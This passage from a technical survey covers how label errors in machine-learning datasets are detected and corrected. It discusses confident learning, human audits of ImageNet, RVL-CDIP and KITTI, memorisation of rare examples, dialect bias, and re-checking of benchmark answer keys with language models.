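| ImageNet (validation set) | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
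| QuickDraw | Doodles | 2,500 (sample) | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Forum posts | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 (sample) | 732 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the estimated error rate was 3.3%.

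The "confirmed" flags include more than strict label errors. Of the 725 confirmed film reviews, a majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173. They reached no majority on the other 552, many of which may have no clear answer. Of the 2,916 confirmed ImageNet images, a majority chose the suggested class for 1,428, both classes for 597 and neither for 293, while 598 had no majority. In the nine datasets with such a breakdown, a majority backed the model's suggestion for only 23% of the flags checked.

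### Why the error rates are lower bounds

The estimated error rates count every unflagged label as correct, although the crowd workers didn't check any of those labels. To find out how many errors this missed in ImageNet, three of the researchers and an experienced labeller reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images without knowing which had been flagged. At least two of them judged each image, and they discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

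Reviewers found a problem with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. About 89% of ImageNet's validation images are unflagged, so counting the problems among them raises the estimated error rate by about 14 percentage points, from 6% to about 20%. More than half of the problems among unflagged images were pictures that showed both classes. Without such pictures, the shares fall to 28% and 7%, which would put the overall error rate at about 9%.

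Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators draw boxes around the prominent objects in each of the 50,000 validation images (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026). They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from several classes. That is roughly 6,000 wrong labels, so the 2021 audit confirmed at most about half of them.

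### What happened to the model rankings

Correcting the confirmed errors barely changed the ranking of 34 pretrained ImageNet models. But the ranking changed greatly when Northcutt and colleagues tested the models only on the 1,428 images for which workers had agreed on a new label. When the corrected labels replaced the original ones, the large network NASNet fell from first to 29th, with 66% accuracy, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first, with 82%.

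One explanation is that larger models learn systematic labelling errors better, so they reproduce them on the test set. Another is that researchers chose the designs of newer models by their scores on these same labels. The image selection may also have favoured networks similar to the ResNet-50 that supplied the suggestions workers could confirm.

The effect on the whole ranking depends on how common such errors are. In ImageNet, the 1,428 images make up 2.9% of the examples that have an agreed label. If that share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would score higher than ResNet-50 on corrected labels, but people who saw only the original labels would still choose ResNet-50.

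### Why rare errors produce many false flags

Suppose that 3% of 100,000 labels are wrong, and that a detector catches 80% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct labels. It flags 2,400 of the 3,000 wrong labels and 4,850 of the 97,000 correct ones. Its precision is therefore 2,400/7,250, or 33%, even though it makes few mistakes on either group. If π is the error rate, r the recall and f the share of correct labels flagged, then:

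precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The same detector gives very different lists on datasets with different error rates.

| Labels that are wrong | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 3% | 2,400 | 4,850 | 33% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 30% | 24,000 | 3,500 | 87% |

On MNIST, for example, confident learning flagged fewer than 1% of the correct labels, but these 85 false flags outnumbered the 15 confirmed errors. Precision can still be high when the error rate is low. 20 Newsgroups and AudioSet have error rates just above 1%, but the method flagged fewer than two in every thousand of their correct labels, and workers confirmed almost 90% of its flags.

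Precision is also higher near the top of the ranking. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new ImageNet annotations to check a ranking by the average probability that 66 classifiers gave to each image's given label. Among the 3.8% of images with the lowest probability, 58% of the labels were wrong, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. This short list contains only about a fifth of all the errors. Flagging every image that a single ResNet-50 misclassifies gives a longer list, with a quarter of the images and about 63% of the errors, but only 28% of its labels are wrong.

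Many false flags near the top are still worth knowing about. Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects.

### Audits of other kinds of data

Medical images have given mixed results. For *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), medical crowd workers reviewed all 16,577 photographs in a collection covering 114 skin conditions and judged 32% of the diagnoses to be clearly wrong. Confident learning had an AUC of 0.48 at detecting these errors, slightly worse than guessing. For every method tested, at most 35 of the first 100 flags were errors, about as many as in a random sample, although with so many errors even a mediocre detector should produce a precise list.

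Mistakes in the reference labels may explain part of this, because they make any detector look closer to guessing than it is. When three dermatologists judged 400 of the images, their majority verdict matched the crowd's on only 67%, and they often disagreed with each other. The sample contained unusually many uncertain cases, so agreement on the whole collection is probably higher.

The flags were more useful in a much smaller check of blood smears for *Trypanosoma cruzi*, the parasite that causes Chagas disease. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes how three epidemiologists re-scored 84 images without seeing the labels, including all 44 images on which the model and the label disagreed. The panel overturned 6 of the 11 labels that were negative when the model detected a parasite, and 3 of the 33 that were positive when it detected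 none.

The panel also re-scored 40 images on which the model and the label agreed. It overturned none of the 20 positive labels but 5 of the 20 negative ones. Negative labels were about twice as likely to be overturned when the model disagreed with them (6 out of 11), although the numbers are very small. Without the unflagged images for comparison, that result would have looked like stronger evidence for the model.

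In object detection, the labels are boxes drawn around objects, and the most common error is a missing box. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated images from four datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Checking every detection without a matching label would have found almost all the errors, but at most 2.1% of these flags were right. The best method ranked flags by the detector's confidence. With the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall, 28% to 57% of its flags were right, and it found 44% to 62% of the errors. Three specialised methods did worse, although they had performed well on artificially added errors.

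Some of these "errors" arise because the new annotators followed different rules from the original ones. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes, the original annotators left whole regions unlabelled on purpose. The new annotators marked everything visible and added 22,710 objects, equal to 57% of the original number. Counting only larger objects that people recognised with high agreement reduced this to 961, or 2.4% of the original number.

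An audit of automatically produced labels for product descriptions in *SynthAVE* (2026) shows why reviewers should also sample labels that nobody flagged. Disagreements between automatic judgements flagged 11.1% of cases. An expert found that 66.8% of the flagged labels were wrong, compared with an estimated 2.4% of the rest. The flagged group therefore contained about 78% of all errors, and correcting it lowered the estimated error rate from 9.5% to 2.1%. These figures rely on a single expert being right.

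### How reviewers can get it wrong

A reviewer who sees a suggested label may accept it too easily. Penquitt and colleagues measured this by showing people the same objects with and without a proposed class. The proposal raised the average share of votes for that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in the COCO dataset and by 7.0 points in Pascal VOC, but not at all in KITTI. These proposals came from earlier annotators, so a model's suggestions could have a larger or smaller effect.

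The ImageNet audit had similar results. Among the 934 flagged images that both crowd workers and experts reviewed, most workers chose the model's suggestion for 205, while the experts chose it for 165. The experts judged both the original label and the suggestion wrong for 99 images, compared with 53 for the workers. For example, a picture of a camel spider was labelled "tick", and the workers accepted the model's suggestion of "scorpion", although a camel spider is neither. The workers' lack of time or knowledge could also explain the difference, since the experts spent about 67 seconds on each image.

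Suggestions can also help annotators notice objects they might otherwise miss. Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators model predictions for this reason, but warn that the predictions may have influenced some decisions. They report an earlier test on difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, who accepted its answer or added it to their own in about half the cases. The annotators may have been correcting real mistakes, or the model's answers may have swayed them. Having another group label the same images without suggestions would help distinguish between these explanations.

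Some tasks are hard even for specialists. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists make errors in 3% to 5% of their daily work and that different readers disagree in nearly 25% of cases on certain tasks. If the original labels are already fairly good, careless review can make them worse. In the example with 100,000 labels, reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time would correct 2,700 of the 3,000 errors if they checked everything, but they would also spoil 9,700 correct labels. If they checked only the 7,250 flagged labels, they would correct 2,160 errors and spoil 485 correct labels.

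Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) found in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* that correcting pedestrian labels in KITTI could introduce more errors than it removed. This happened with the fastest procedure, which asked 11 people whether a box contained a pedestrian and introduced several hundred new errors. Asking separately whether the object was a real person and what that person was doing took about 50% more time but introduced fewer errors.

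### Removing, relabelling or down-weighting

After flagging labels, developers can remove the examples, replace their labels or give them less weight in training. Down-weighting multiplies an example's loss by a number between 0 and 1, so a weight of 0 has the same effect as removal. The table shows how these options would affect the same 100,000 labels if the model's suggestion is right for 90% of the wrong labels it flags and human reviewers decide correctly 90% of the time.

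| Treatment of the 7,250 flags | Correct labels in training | Wrong labels in training |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them unchanged | 97,000 | 3,000 |
| Remove them | 92,150 | 600 |
| Give them half weight | 94,575 (weighted) | 1,800 (weighted) |
| Replace every label with the model's suggestion | 94,310 | 5,690 |
| Have people review and correct them | 98,675 | 1,325 |

Automatic replacement nearly doubles the number of errors, because two thirds of the flags are false. It reduces errors only if precision is above 1/(1 + s), where s is the share of wrong labels for which the suggested replacement is right. If s is 90%, precision must be above 53%. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) examined a mostly automatic correction of CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text with names labelled, and found that many of the new labels were themselves wrong.

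Removing flagged training examples from real datasets has had modest effects, as in the experiments of Pleiss and colleagues on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. MIT's lecture argues for removing examples rather than down-weighting them, because weights based on a model's imperfect probabilities can pass its mistakes on to the next model. This argument helps explain the design of confident learning, but it isn't a measured comparison of the two approaches.

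Relabelling a test set changes a model's measured accuracy. Guo rescored the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard, a test set of pictures that an earlier model could not classify. Adding the newly found classes to the accepted answers raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this still gave credit for answers that matched wrong original labels. When Guo accepted only the new classes and left out images that had none, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained points for answers previously counted as wrong but lost points it had received for matching wrong labels.

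Relabelling the test set under new rules can change which of two models scores higher. On KITTI's original labels, YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on KITTI, had an average precision of 74.7%, while the general-purpose detector Grounding DINO had 29.2%. On the new labels of Penquitt and colleagues, YOLOv8-L fell to 26.7% and Grounding DINO rose to 39.4%. YOLOv8-L had learned from labels that left out many of the objects included in the new ones.

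## When do the methods miss errors or flag correct labels?

YOLOv8-L learned the omissions in KITTI's original labels, so comparing its predictions with those labels will fail to find many of the missing boxes. Comparing predictions with labels also commonly flags correct labels, which can happen when the model has seen too few similar examples or when competent people disagree about the answer.

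### Errors that the model learns as a rule

A method that uses only the examples and their labels cannot determine whether a label applied consistently to one kind of example is wrong. Suppose the people who label an office archive always label memos printed on letterhead as "letter", although the written criteria say that these pages are memos. A second archive has the same pages and labels, but under its criteria these pages are letters. Because the two datasets are identical, the method must produce the same flags for both, apart from chance differences between training runs. If it flags 70% of these pages, it finds 70% of the errors in the first archive but wrongly flags 70% of the same pages in the second. Flagging none of them avoids the false flags but misses every one of these errors in the first archive. A larger network or a better score cannot help, because the archives differ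 only in their criteria, which the method does not use.

Detection methods deal with this ambiguity by assuming the more common label is right. Confident learning's theorems apply this assumption to whole classes, a condition called a *dominant diagonal*.

A class can meet this condition even if every label in one part of it is wrong. If 20 of 100 memos are on letterhead and annotators label those 20 "letter" and the rest "memo", 80% of memos still have the right label. But the theorems do not apply, because they also assume that every memo has the same chance of a wrong label. Here the chance is 100% for memos on letterhead and zero for the others. A model trained on these labels learns that a letterhead means "letter", so it gives the 20 wrong labels a high probability.

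Methods based on training dynamics have the same problem. The network learns the letterhead rule early because many examples follow it, so these pages get a high average margin and few forgetting events. Second-split forgetting doesn't help either, since the second half of the data follows the same rule.

Many real errors are only partly systematic, and detectors find some of them. The hardest to detect are the ones people are most likely to repeat, which mistake one class for a related one. Li and colleagues tested their label-swap audit on the human labels of CIFAR-100N, where 35% of the wrong labels named a class from the same broad group as the true class. The audit found 28% of these errors and 54% of the others. In another test, they changed labels in a dataset of 1,000 classes. The audit found 97% of the labels changed to a random species but only 49% of those changed to a related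 one.

### The RVL-CDIP audit

RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, taken from documents that litigation forced US tobacco companies to make public. Its creators never published definitions of the categories, so there was no standard for deciding which labels were wrong. Stefan Larson and Kevin Leach had to write one before they could count errors for *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*.

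The researchers began by reading 1,000 pages from each category. Both "budget" and "invoice" contained scanned cheques, but cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages and 3.8% of the invoice pages, so the new criteria assign cheques to "budget". If the criteria had assigned them to "invoice" instead, the cheques labelled "budget" would be the errors. The measured error rate therefore depends partly on choices like this one.

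Seven student volunteers then checked all 400,000 pages against the criteria over about two years. The project lead reviewed every label they rejected or were unsure about. The audit found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Of all the pages, 5.2% fitted none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different category, and 1.5% fitted more than one. On a sample of 1,500 pages, agreement between reviewers was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some of the verdicts are doubtful.

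Error rates ranged from 1.5% for "resume" to 31.3% for "letter", and many of the mislabeled pages in a category belonged in the same other category. The reviewers moved 3,878 pages out of "letter", 84% of which were memos, and 2,129 pages out of "invoice", 87% of which belonged in "budget".

A model can learn a wrong rule from mislabeled examples. The collection includes placeholder pages that say only that an image is not available online. These pages belong in no category, but most are labeled "advertisement". The test set contains 54 of them, and all 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every one. Comparing predictions with labels can therefore flag only the 11 pages with a different label.

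To test confident learning, they trained eleven kinds of model on the training set and used cleanlab to check the 40,000 test pages. Depending on the model, it found 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels that the human review had judged wrong or doubtful, and 40% to 57% of its flags were right. The table shows averages over the models for five of the categories.

| Given label | Wrong or doubtful labels | Pages flagged | Precision | Recall |
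|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 68.5% | 12.3% |
| budget | 21.3% | 5.2% | 63.5% | 14.9% |
| email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| presentation | 6.3% | 9.0% | 29.3% | 40.2% |
| resume | 1.5% | 1.6% | 39.1% | 32.0% |

Letters had almost five times as many wrong labels as presentations, but anyone relying on the number of flags would conclude that presentations needed more attention.

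Stricter thresholds explain only a small part of the low recall. Simple disagreement found 23.5% to 38.4% of the wrong labels. For the remaining 62% to 76%, a model that had never trained on the page predicted the label that the reviewers rejected. This is strong evidence that the models had learned the labelling habits behind the errors. The count overstates the problem a little because it includes pages that fit several categories, where the given label is one of the acceptable answers.

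A more accurate model does not necessarily find more label errors. LayoutLMv3, which reads a page's text, layout and image, agreed with the original test labels most often (94.8%) but found the fewest errors. The other ten models showed no clear trend. Larson and Leach also ranked the pages by cleanlab's quality score and took as many pages as there were wrong labels. Between 34.5% and 40% of the pages they took had a wrong label, about three times the share in a random sample.

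Human reviewers can also miss systematic errors if they see only a few examples. Press releases appear under both "news_article" and "presentation", and the reviewers had to read many pages from both categories before they noticed that press releases were more common under "presentation". The estimated error rate was 9.8% in an earlier check of 16,000 training pages and 10.5% in the full review.

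### Rare examples with correct labels

A correct label can also look like an error when the example is unusual, such as the only kiwi in a large collection of bird pictures. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why this problem is hard to avoid and why removing such examples can make a model less accurate.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as species of birds photographed from different angles. A few are common, while a *long tail* of others are rare. In a dataset of n examples, many rare subpopulations will appear only once. Some of these single examples come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n, which will probably turn up again in new data. Others come from subpopulations so rare that the model may never encounter them again. One example is not enough to tell which kind it is, so a learner has to memorise both kinds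 to do well on the first.

If the labels are correct, Feldman proves a lower bound on the cost of failing to fit these single examples:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples not fitted)

τ = average of α²(1 − α)^(n−1) / average of α(1 − α)^(n−1)

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and the averages are over the possible frequencies. The chance of seeing a subpopulation exactly once is nα(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears once in the dataset. This is a reasonable measure of the error added by not fitting that one example, because fitting it can improve predictions for the whole subpopulation.

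Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and not fitting one of them adds about 0.47/n to the expected error, where n is the number of examples. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. A filter that deleted all of them would raise the error by a similar amount, since the learner could then only guess the classes of their subpopulations.

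The argument also covers wrong labels. If a mislabelled picture has many correctly labelled neighbours, the learner can infer the true class from them and doesn't need to memorise the wrong label. If the picture has no such neighbours, the given label is still the best guess as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. If 95% of these isolated examples have correct labels, deleting them all removes 19 correct labels for every wrong one, and the rest of the data doesn't show which labels are wrong.

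#### How much memorised examples contribute

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on subsets of ImageNet. They estimated each image's memorisation score by comparing the networks that had trained on it with those that had not, because measuring it exactly would require retraining a network without each example in turn.

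About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. Some of these pictures were mislabelled, but as a group they were more useful for training than average.

In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training pictures had a memorisation score above 0.25. Northcutt and colleagues estimated in a 2021 audit that at least 5.85% of the test labels were wrong. Even if the error rate in the training set were three times as high, at least half of these 18,099 pictures would have correct labels. Cross-validation gives many of the 18,099 a low self-confidence, because networks often get pictures with high memorisation scores wrong unless they have trained on them.

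Feldman and Zhang also looked for training pictures that strongly affected individual test pictures. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, covering 888 test pictures, 774 of which appeared in only one pair. Removing the training pictures in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, reduced test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test pictures fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

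Part of this effect comes from how the dataset was put together. The strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which would be less common in new data. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of these showed similar objects in different photographs. The experiment supports Feldman's claim that a single unusual example can matter, although the benefit may be smaller in practice.

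#### Can forgetting separate rare examples from errors?

Maini and colleagues designed second-split forgetting for this problem. The method flags the examples that a network forgets soonest when it trains on new data. They also combined each example's forgetting rank with its learning rank, which raised the AUC for detecting wrong labels on CIFAR-100 from 0.87 with forgetting time alone to 0.93.

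In both the proof and the simulation, all the mislabelled examples came from common groups, so neither shows whether the method catches wrong labels on rare examples. If a kiwi is labelled "dog" and the second half of the data contains no kiwis, little in that half pushes the network to change its prediction. The method may then fail to flag the wrong label, for the same reason that it doesn't flag correct labels on rare examples.

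### Minority groups and dialects

Rare examples often come from particular groups of people. Feldman and Zhang conclude that methods that limit memorisation will reduce accuracy more for groups with few examples in the data. Deleting examples that the model predicts poorly could have a similar effect.

Labels can contain more errors for some groups than for others. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) cites research showing that crowd workers are more likely to label posts in African American English as toxic, even when speakers of the dialect do not consider them toxic. A model trained on such labels may learn this bias, so comparing its predictions with the labels may miss incorrect "toxic" labels and flag correct "not toxic" ones.

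Confident learning's class thresholds do not prevent this, because each one is an average over the whole class. Suppose 1,000 posts are correctly labeled "not toxic", and 100 of them are in African American English. A biased model gives those 100 a "toxic" probability of 0.7 and the other 900 a probability of 0.1. The threshold for "not toxic" is then 0.84. If the threshold for "toxic" is 0.65, confident learning flags all 100 posts in African American English and none of the others.

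Decoupled confident learning trains a separate model and calculates separate thresholds for each group. Separate thresholds could help here even with the biased model's probabilities. If dialect posts labelled "toxic" have an average "toxic" probability of 0.8, the "toxic" threshold for dialect posts is 0.8, and none of the 100 posts reaches it.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky tested the method on 10,000 artificial examples, described as people who do or do not deserve a job offer. The minority group made up 30% of the data, and 40% of its members who deserved an offer had the wrong label, compared with 5% in the majority group. In the majority group, 20% of those who did not deserve an offer were labelled as deserving one. The features that predicted a deserved offer also differed between the groups.

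A single model for everyone tended to repeat these errors, rejecting deserving people from the minority and accepting undeserving people from the majority. Standard confident learning therefore had lower precision and recall than the decoupled version in both groups, especially in the minority. The decoupled version also did better on a hate speech dataset.

The simulation shows that ordinary filtering can treat groups unequally, but it was built to have the problem that the method solves, so it does not show how often filters delete correct labels from minority groups in real datasets. The method also requires knowing which group each example belongs to and having enough examples in each group to train a separate model. If annotators label nearly every post that uses a certain dialect word as toxic, a model trained only on that group's posts will learn that rule too. Only people who understand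 the dialect and work from written criteria can then identify the errors.

### When more than one label is reasonable

A *contested example* is one that careful, competent annotators label differently. Suppose 60% of such annotators would say one sentence follows from another, and 40% would say the text leaves the question open. If a dataset contains many similar pairs of sentences with one label each, a well-trained model will give the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Every example with the less common label has a margin of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.4. In the earlier example of one-sided noise, the 40% of birds mislabelled "dog" had the same margin.

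The model's output is the same whether 40% of the labels are mistakes or 40% of annotators reasonably disagree with the rest. Deleting the labels with negative margins would leave a dataset in which everyone appears to agree. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know why annotators chose their labels.

#### Asking annotators to explain and reconsider

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) designed a procedure for this in *VariErr NLI*. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could choose several labels but had to explain each in one sentence.

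At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it still accepts their own explanation. A label can therefore be valid even if only one person chose it, and a label that others find reasonable can be an error.

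One text says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as five or six cents, and the statement paired with it says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neutral" because the text gives no maximum price, and both later stood by that reasoning. A third chose "contradiction" but later rejected their own explanation for it, although two of the other annotators accepted it. By the study's rule, "contradiction" is an error here.

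Annotators' explanations can also expose simple slips. For a text about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator chose "entailment" and explained, "Both premise and hypothesis suggest that the speaker does not understand." The text has no speaker, and all four annotators later rejected the explanation. The label alone would not have shown whether this was a slip or an unusual reading.

After the second round, 129 of the 878 different labels given to the items (14.7%) counted as errors. The items still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each, so the dataset contained both mistakes and genuine disagreement. The procedure is labor-intensive. Each of the four annotators spent about 41 hours on the 500 items, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per item. It also relies on annotators' second judgments, which the other explanations may have influenced.

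#### How well detectors separated errors from disagreement

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether detectors could find the 129 errors. For each method, the table shows how many of the top 100 flags were errors and the average precision, which summarises precision over the whole ranking.

| Ranking based on | Errors in top 100 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 15 | 14.7% |
| Mean confidence during training | 24 | 22.8% |
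| GPT-3.5's ratings of the explanations | 21 | 17.6% |
| GPT-4's ratings of the explanations | 46 | 31.3% |
| How many of 100 crowd workers chose the label | 35 | 32.5% |
| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 42 | 40.8% |
| The other annotators' judgements of the explanations | 47 | 46.5% |

Mean confidence did only slightly better than chance. Between 18 and 30 of the top 100 flags from the training-dynamics methods were labels on items with just one reasonable answer, and about half or more were valid labels on contested items. The test was hard for these methods because the model trained on only 500 items, without the explanations.

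GPT-4 found almost twice as many errors, but it had access to the explanations. GPT-3.5 had the same access and did no better than mean confidence, so finding more errors apparently requires both the explanations and a model that can evaluate them. Even GPT-4's false flags were mostly valid labels on contested items.

Ranking labels by how many of the four annotators chose them, and breaking ties by the model's mean confidence, gave the best average precision, 50.4%, higher than the other annotators' judgements gave alone. Scores from training dynamics had little correlation with the human judgements, which helps explain why adding them improved the ranking. Several labels per example are therefore a better starting point for finding errors than any score calculated from one label per example.

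#### Can language models write the explanations?

Because human explanations are expensive, *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) uses four open language models to write and rate explanations for every possible label. A label counts as an error if all its explanations get low ratings. The models justified labels too readily. Three of the four wrote explanations for all three labels on every item, while the human annotators gave an average of 1.76.

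This approach did not reliably separate errors from disagreement. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt had a higher average precision than mean confidence did. In that combination, Llama 3.3 70B rated explanations from all four models together and reached 26.8%. GPT-4 had done better with the human explanations, but it is a different model, so the comparison does not show how much they contributed.

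Zuo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the cleaned labels and tested how well the classifiers predicted the answers of 100 crowd workers on other items. Removing the errors that the annotators had identified made these predictions worse. For the language model BERT, the F1 score fell from 58.4% to 55.0%. Removing the labels that language models rejected raised the F1 score in all twelve combinations, to between 58.6% and 64.2%.

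These results do not show that the language models were better at finding errors, because the crowd's answers contain mistakes as well as reasonable disagreement. A classifier can score lower because it no longer predicts mistakes that crowd workers also make. On another measure, which compares the full distribution of answers, BERT did worse in all twelve combinations. Zuo and colleagues warn that language models may carry social biases that exclude minority views, and suggest keeping low-rated labels for further review.

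Repeated judgements can also show whether disagreement comes from the item or the person. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the VariErr data to estimate how difficult each item is and how consistently the annotators differ. An annotator who often chooses "neutral" where others see a contradiction may be applying a stricter standard rather than making random mistakes.

### What each detector tends to do

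The table compares how the main methods treat four kinds of examples. The entries for contested examples under the two forgetting methods are predictions based on how the methods work.

| Method | Shared error, such as a memo on letterhead always labelled "letter" | Isolated error, such as one sparrow labelled "dog" | Rare example with a correct label | Contested example with the less common label |
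|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Misses it, because the model predicts the wrong label | Usually flags it | Flags it if another class reaches its threshold | Often leaves it out of the counts, but ranking rules may flag it |
| AUM or mean confidence | Misses it, because the score is high from early in training | Usually flags it | Gives it a low score and sometimes flags it | Gives it a low score and often flags it |
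| Forgetting counts | Miss it, because the network learns it early and keeps it | Can miss it if the network learns it late | Often rank it as suspicious | Probably rank it as suspicious |
| Second-split forgetting | Misses it, because the second half contains the same error | Usually flags it | Usually spares it | Probably flags it, because the second half favours the more common label |

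## Is a stronger outside model a better judge of labels?

The detectors in the letterhead example failed because the model had learned the archive's wrong rule from its labels. A pretrained language model that never saw those labels has not learned the rule. If an auditor gives it each page with the written criteria, which the other methods lacked, it may well choose "memo" for all 20 pages. The check also needs no training run, so it works even on a dataset of 50 examples.

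The outside model also makes errors, however, some of them systematic. Without written criteria, it applies whatever notion of a memo it learned in training. It may also have seen the labels after all, because developers train language models on large parts of the internet, where many well-known datasets are available.

### Re-annotating established datasets

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tried this on four English datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another, such as a summary with its source. They gave 160 examples from each dataset to GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with four different prompts per model, and averaged the resulting probabilities. Two of the researchers then judged the examples where the average favoured a label other than the given one, without seeing either label. The last column of the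 table is the third column divided by the second.

| Dataset | Models differ from given label | Given label wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

One BEGIN example pairs a passage calling Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016 with the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016." The given label was "inconsistent", and the models gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98.

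Precision rose with the models' confidence. When they gave the other label a probability above 95%, more than two thirds of the given labels were wrong. With only two possible labels, automatic correction fixes more labels than it breaks when precision is above 50%, so it would help here. Nahum and colleagues found that flipping the labels flagged with high confidence in the training data worked better than removing those examples, and that cleaning improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%.

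Correcting the test labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model fine-tuned on the original labels, fell from 76% to 73% and dropped from second to eighth place among nine models. One would expect this if DeBERTa-v3 had learned the labelling errors and the outside models had not. But the design also favours the language models, because the researchers rechecked a label only when the models' average differed from it. Corrections could therefore raise the accuracy of that average but never lower it, and any mistake the models shared with the original annotators still counted as correct.

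For the same reason, the error rates in the table are probably too low. Some of the errors are also matters of judgement, since the two researchers disagreed on about a quarter of the examples before discussing them.

Nahum and colleagues argue that a language model that had already seen the datasets would miss errors, because it would repeat the wrong labels it had memorised. This supports their claim that the errors they did find are real. It also means that close agreement between a language model and a famous dataset is weak evidence that the dataset has few label errors.

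### Re-checking answer keys

A benchmark's answer key is also a list of labels. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* distinguishes among wrong keys, ambiguous questions, and grading faults, such as rejecting "4.00" when the key is "4". *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced a rechecked subset called MMLU-Redux, describes several kinds of error in MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. These include questions that lack necessary context and keys copied incorrectly, so that answer B in the source became C in the benchmark.

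In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance used agreement between models to look for more incorrect answer keys in MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 of the questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these disputes. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61.

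One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer key marked "both fall" as correct. All twelve models chose "net exports fall and GDP stays the same", which is correct because GDP includes only what a country produces.

The precision of this test was at least 91%, even if the key was right in all six unresolved cases. Its recall was much lower, as the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. A single dissenting model prevents a flag, and an ambiguous question may split the models' answers. MMLU has also been public for years, so some models may have memorised its wrong keys.

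Medical questions are harder to settle. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the answer keys of 612 questions. On most of them, the leading models had disagreed or none of the study's twelve models had matched the key. The auditor saw only the question, the options and the key, and had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second model-based review, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined every flagged question, and 125 remained flagged. These included 60 of the 445 questions on which the leading models had disagreed. Of those 60, the audit rated only four keys as wrong and two as outdated. It rated 39 questions as ambiguous or flawed and found a second, equally defensible answer to the other 15. Most of the 60 are therefore contested examples, and clinicians have yet to review them.

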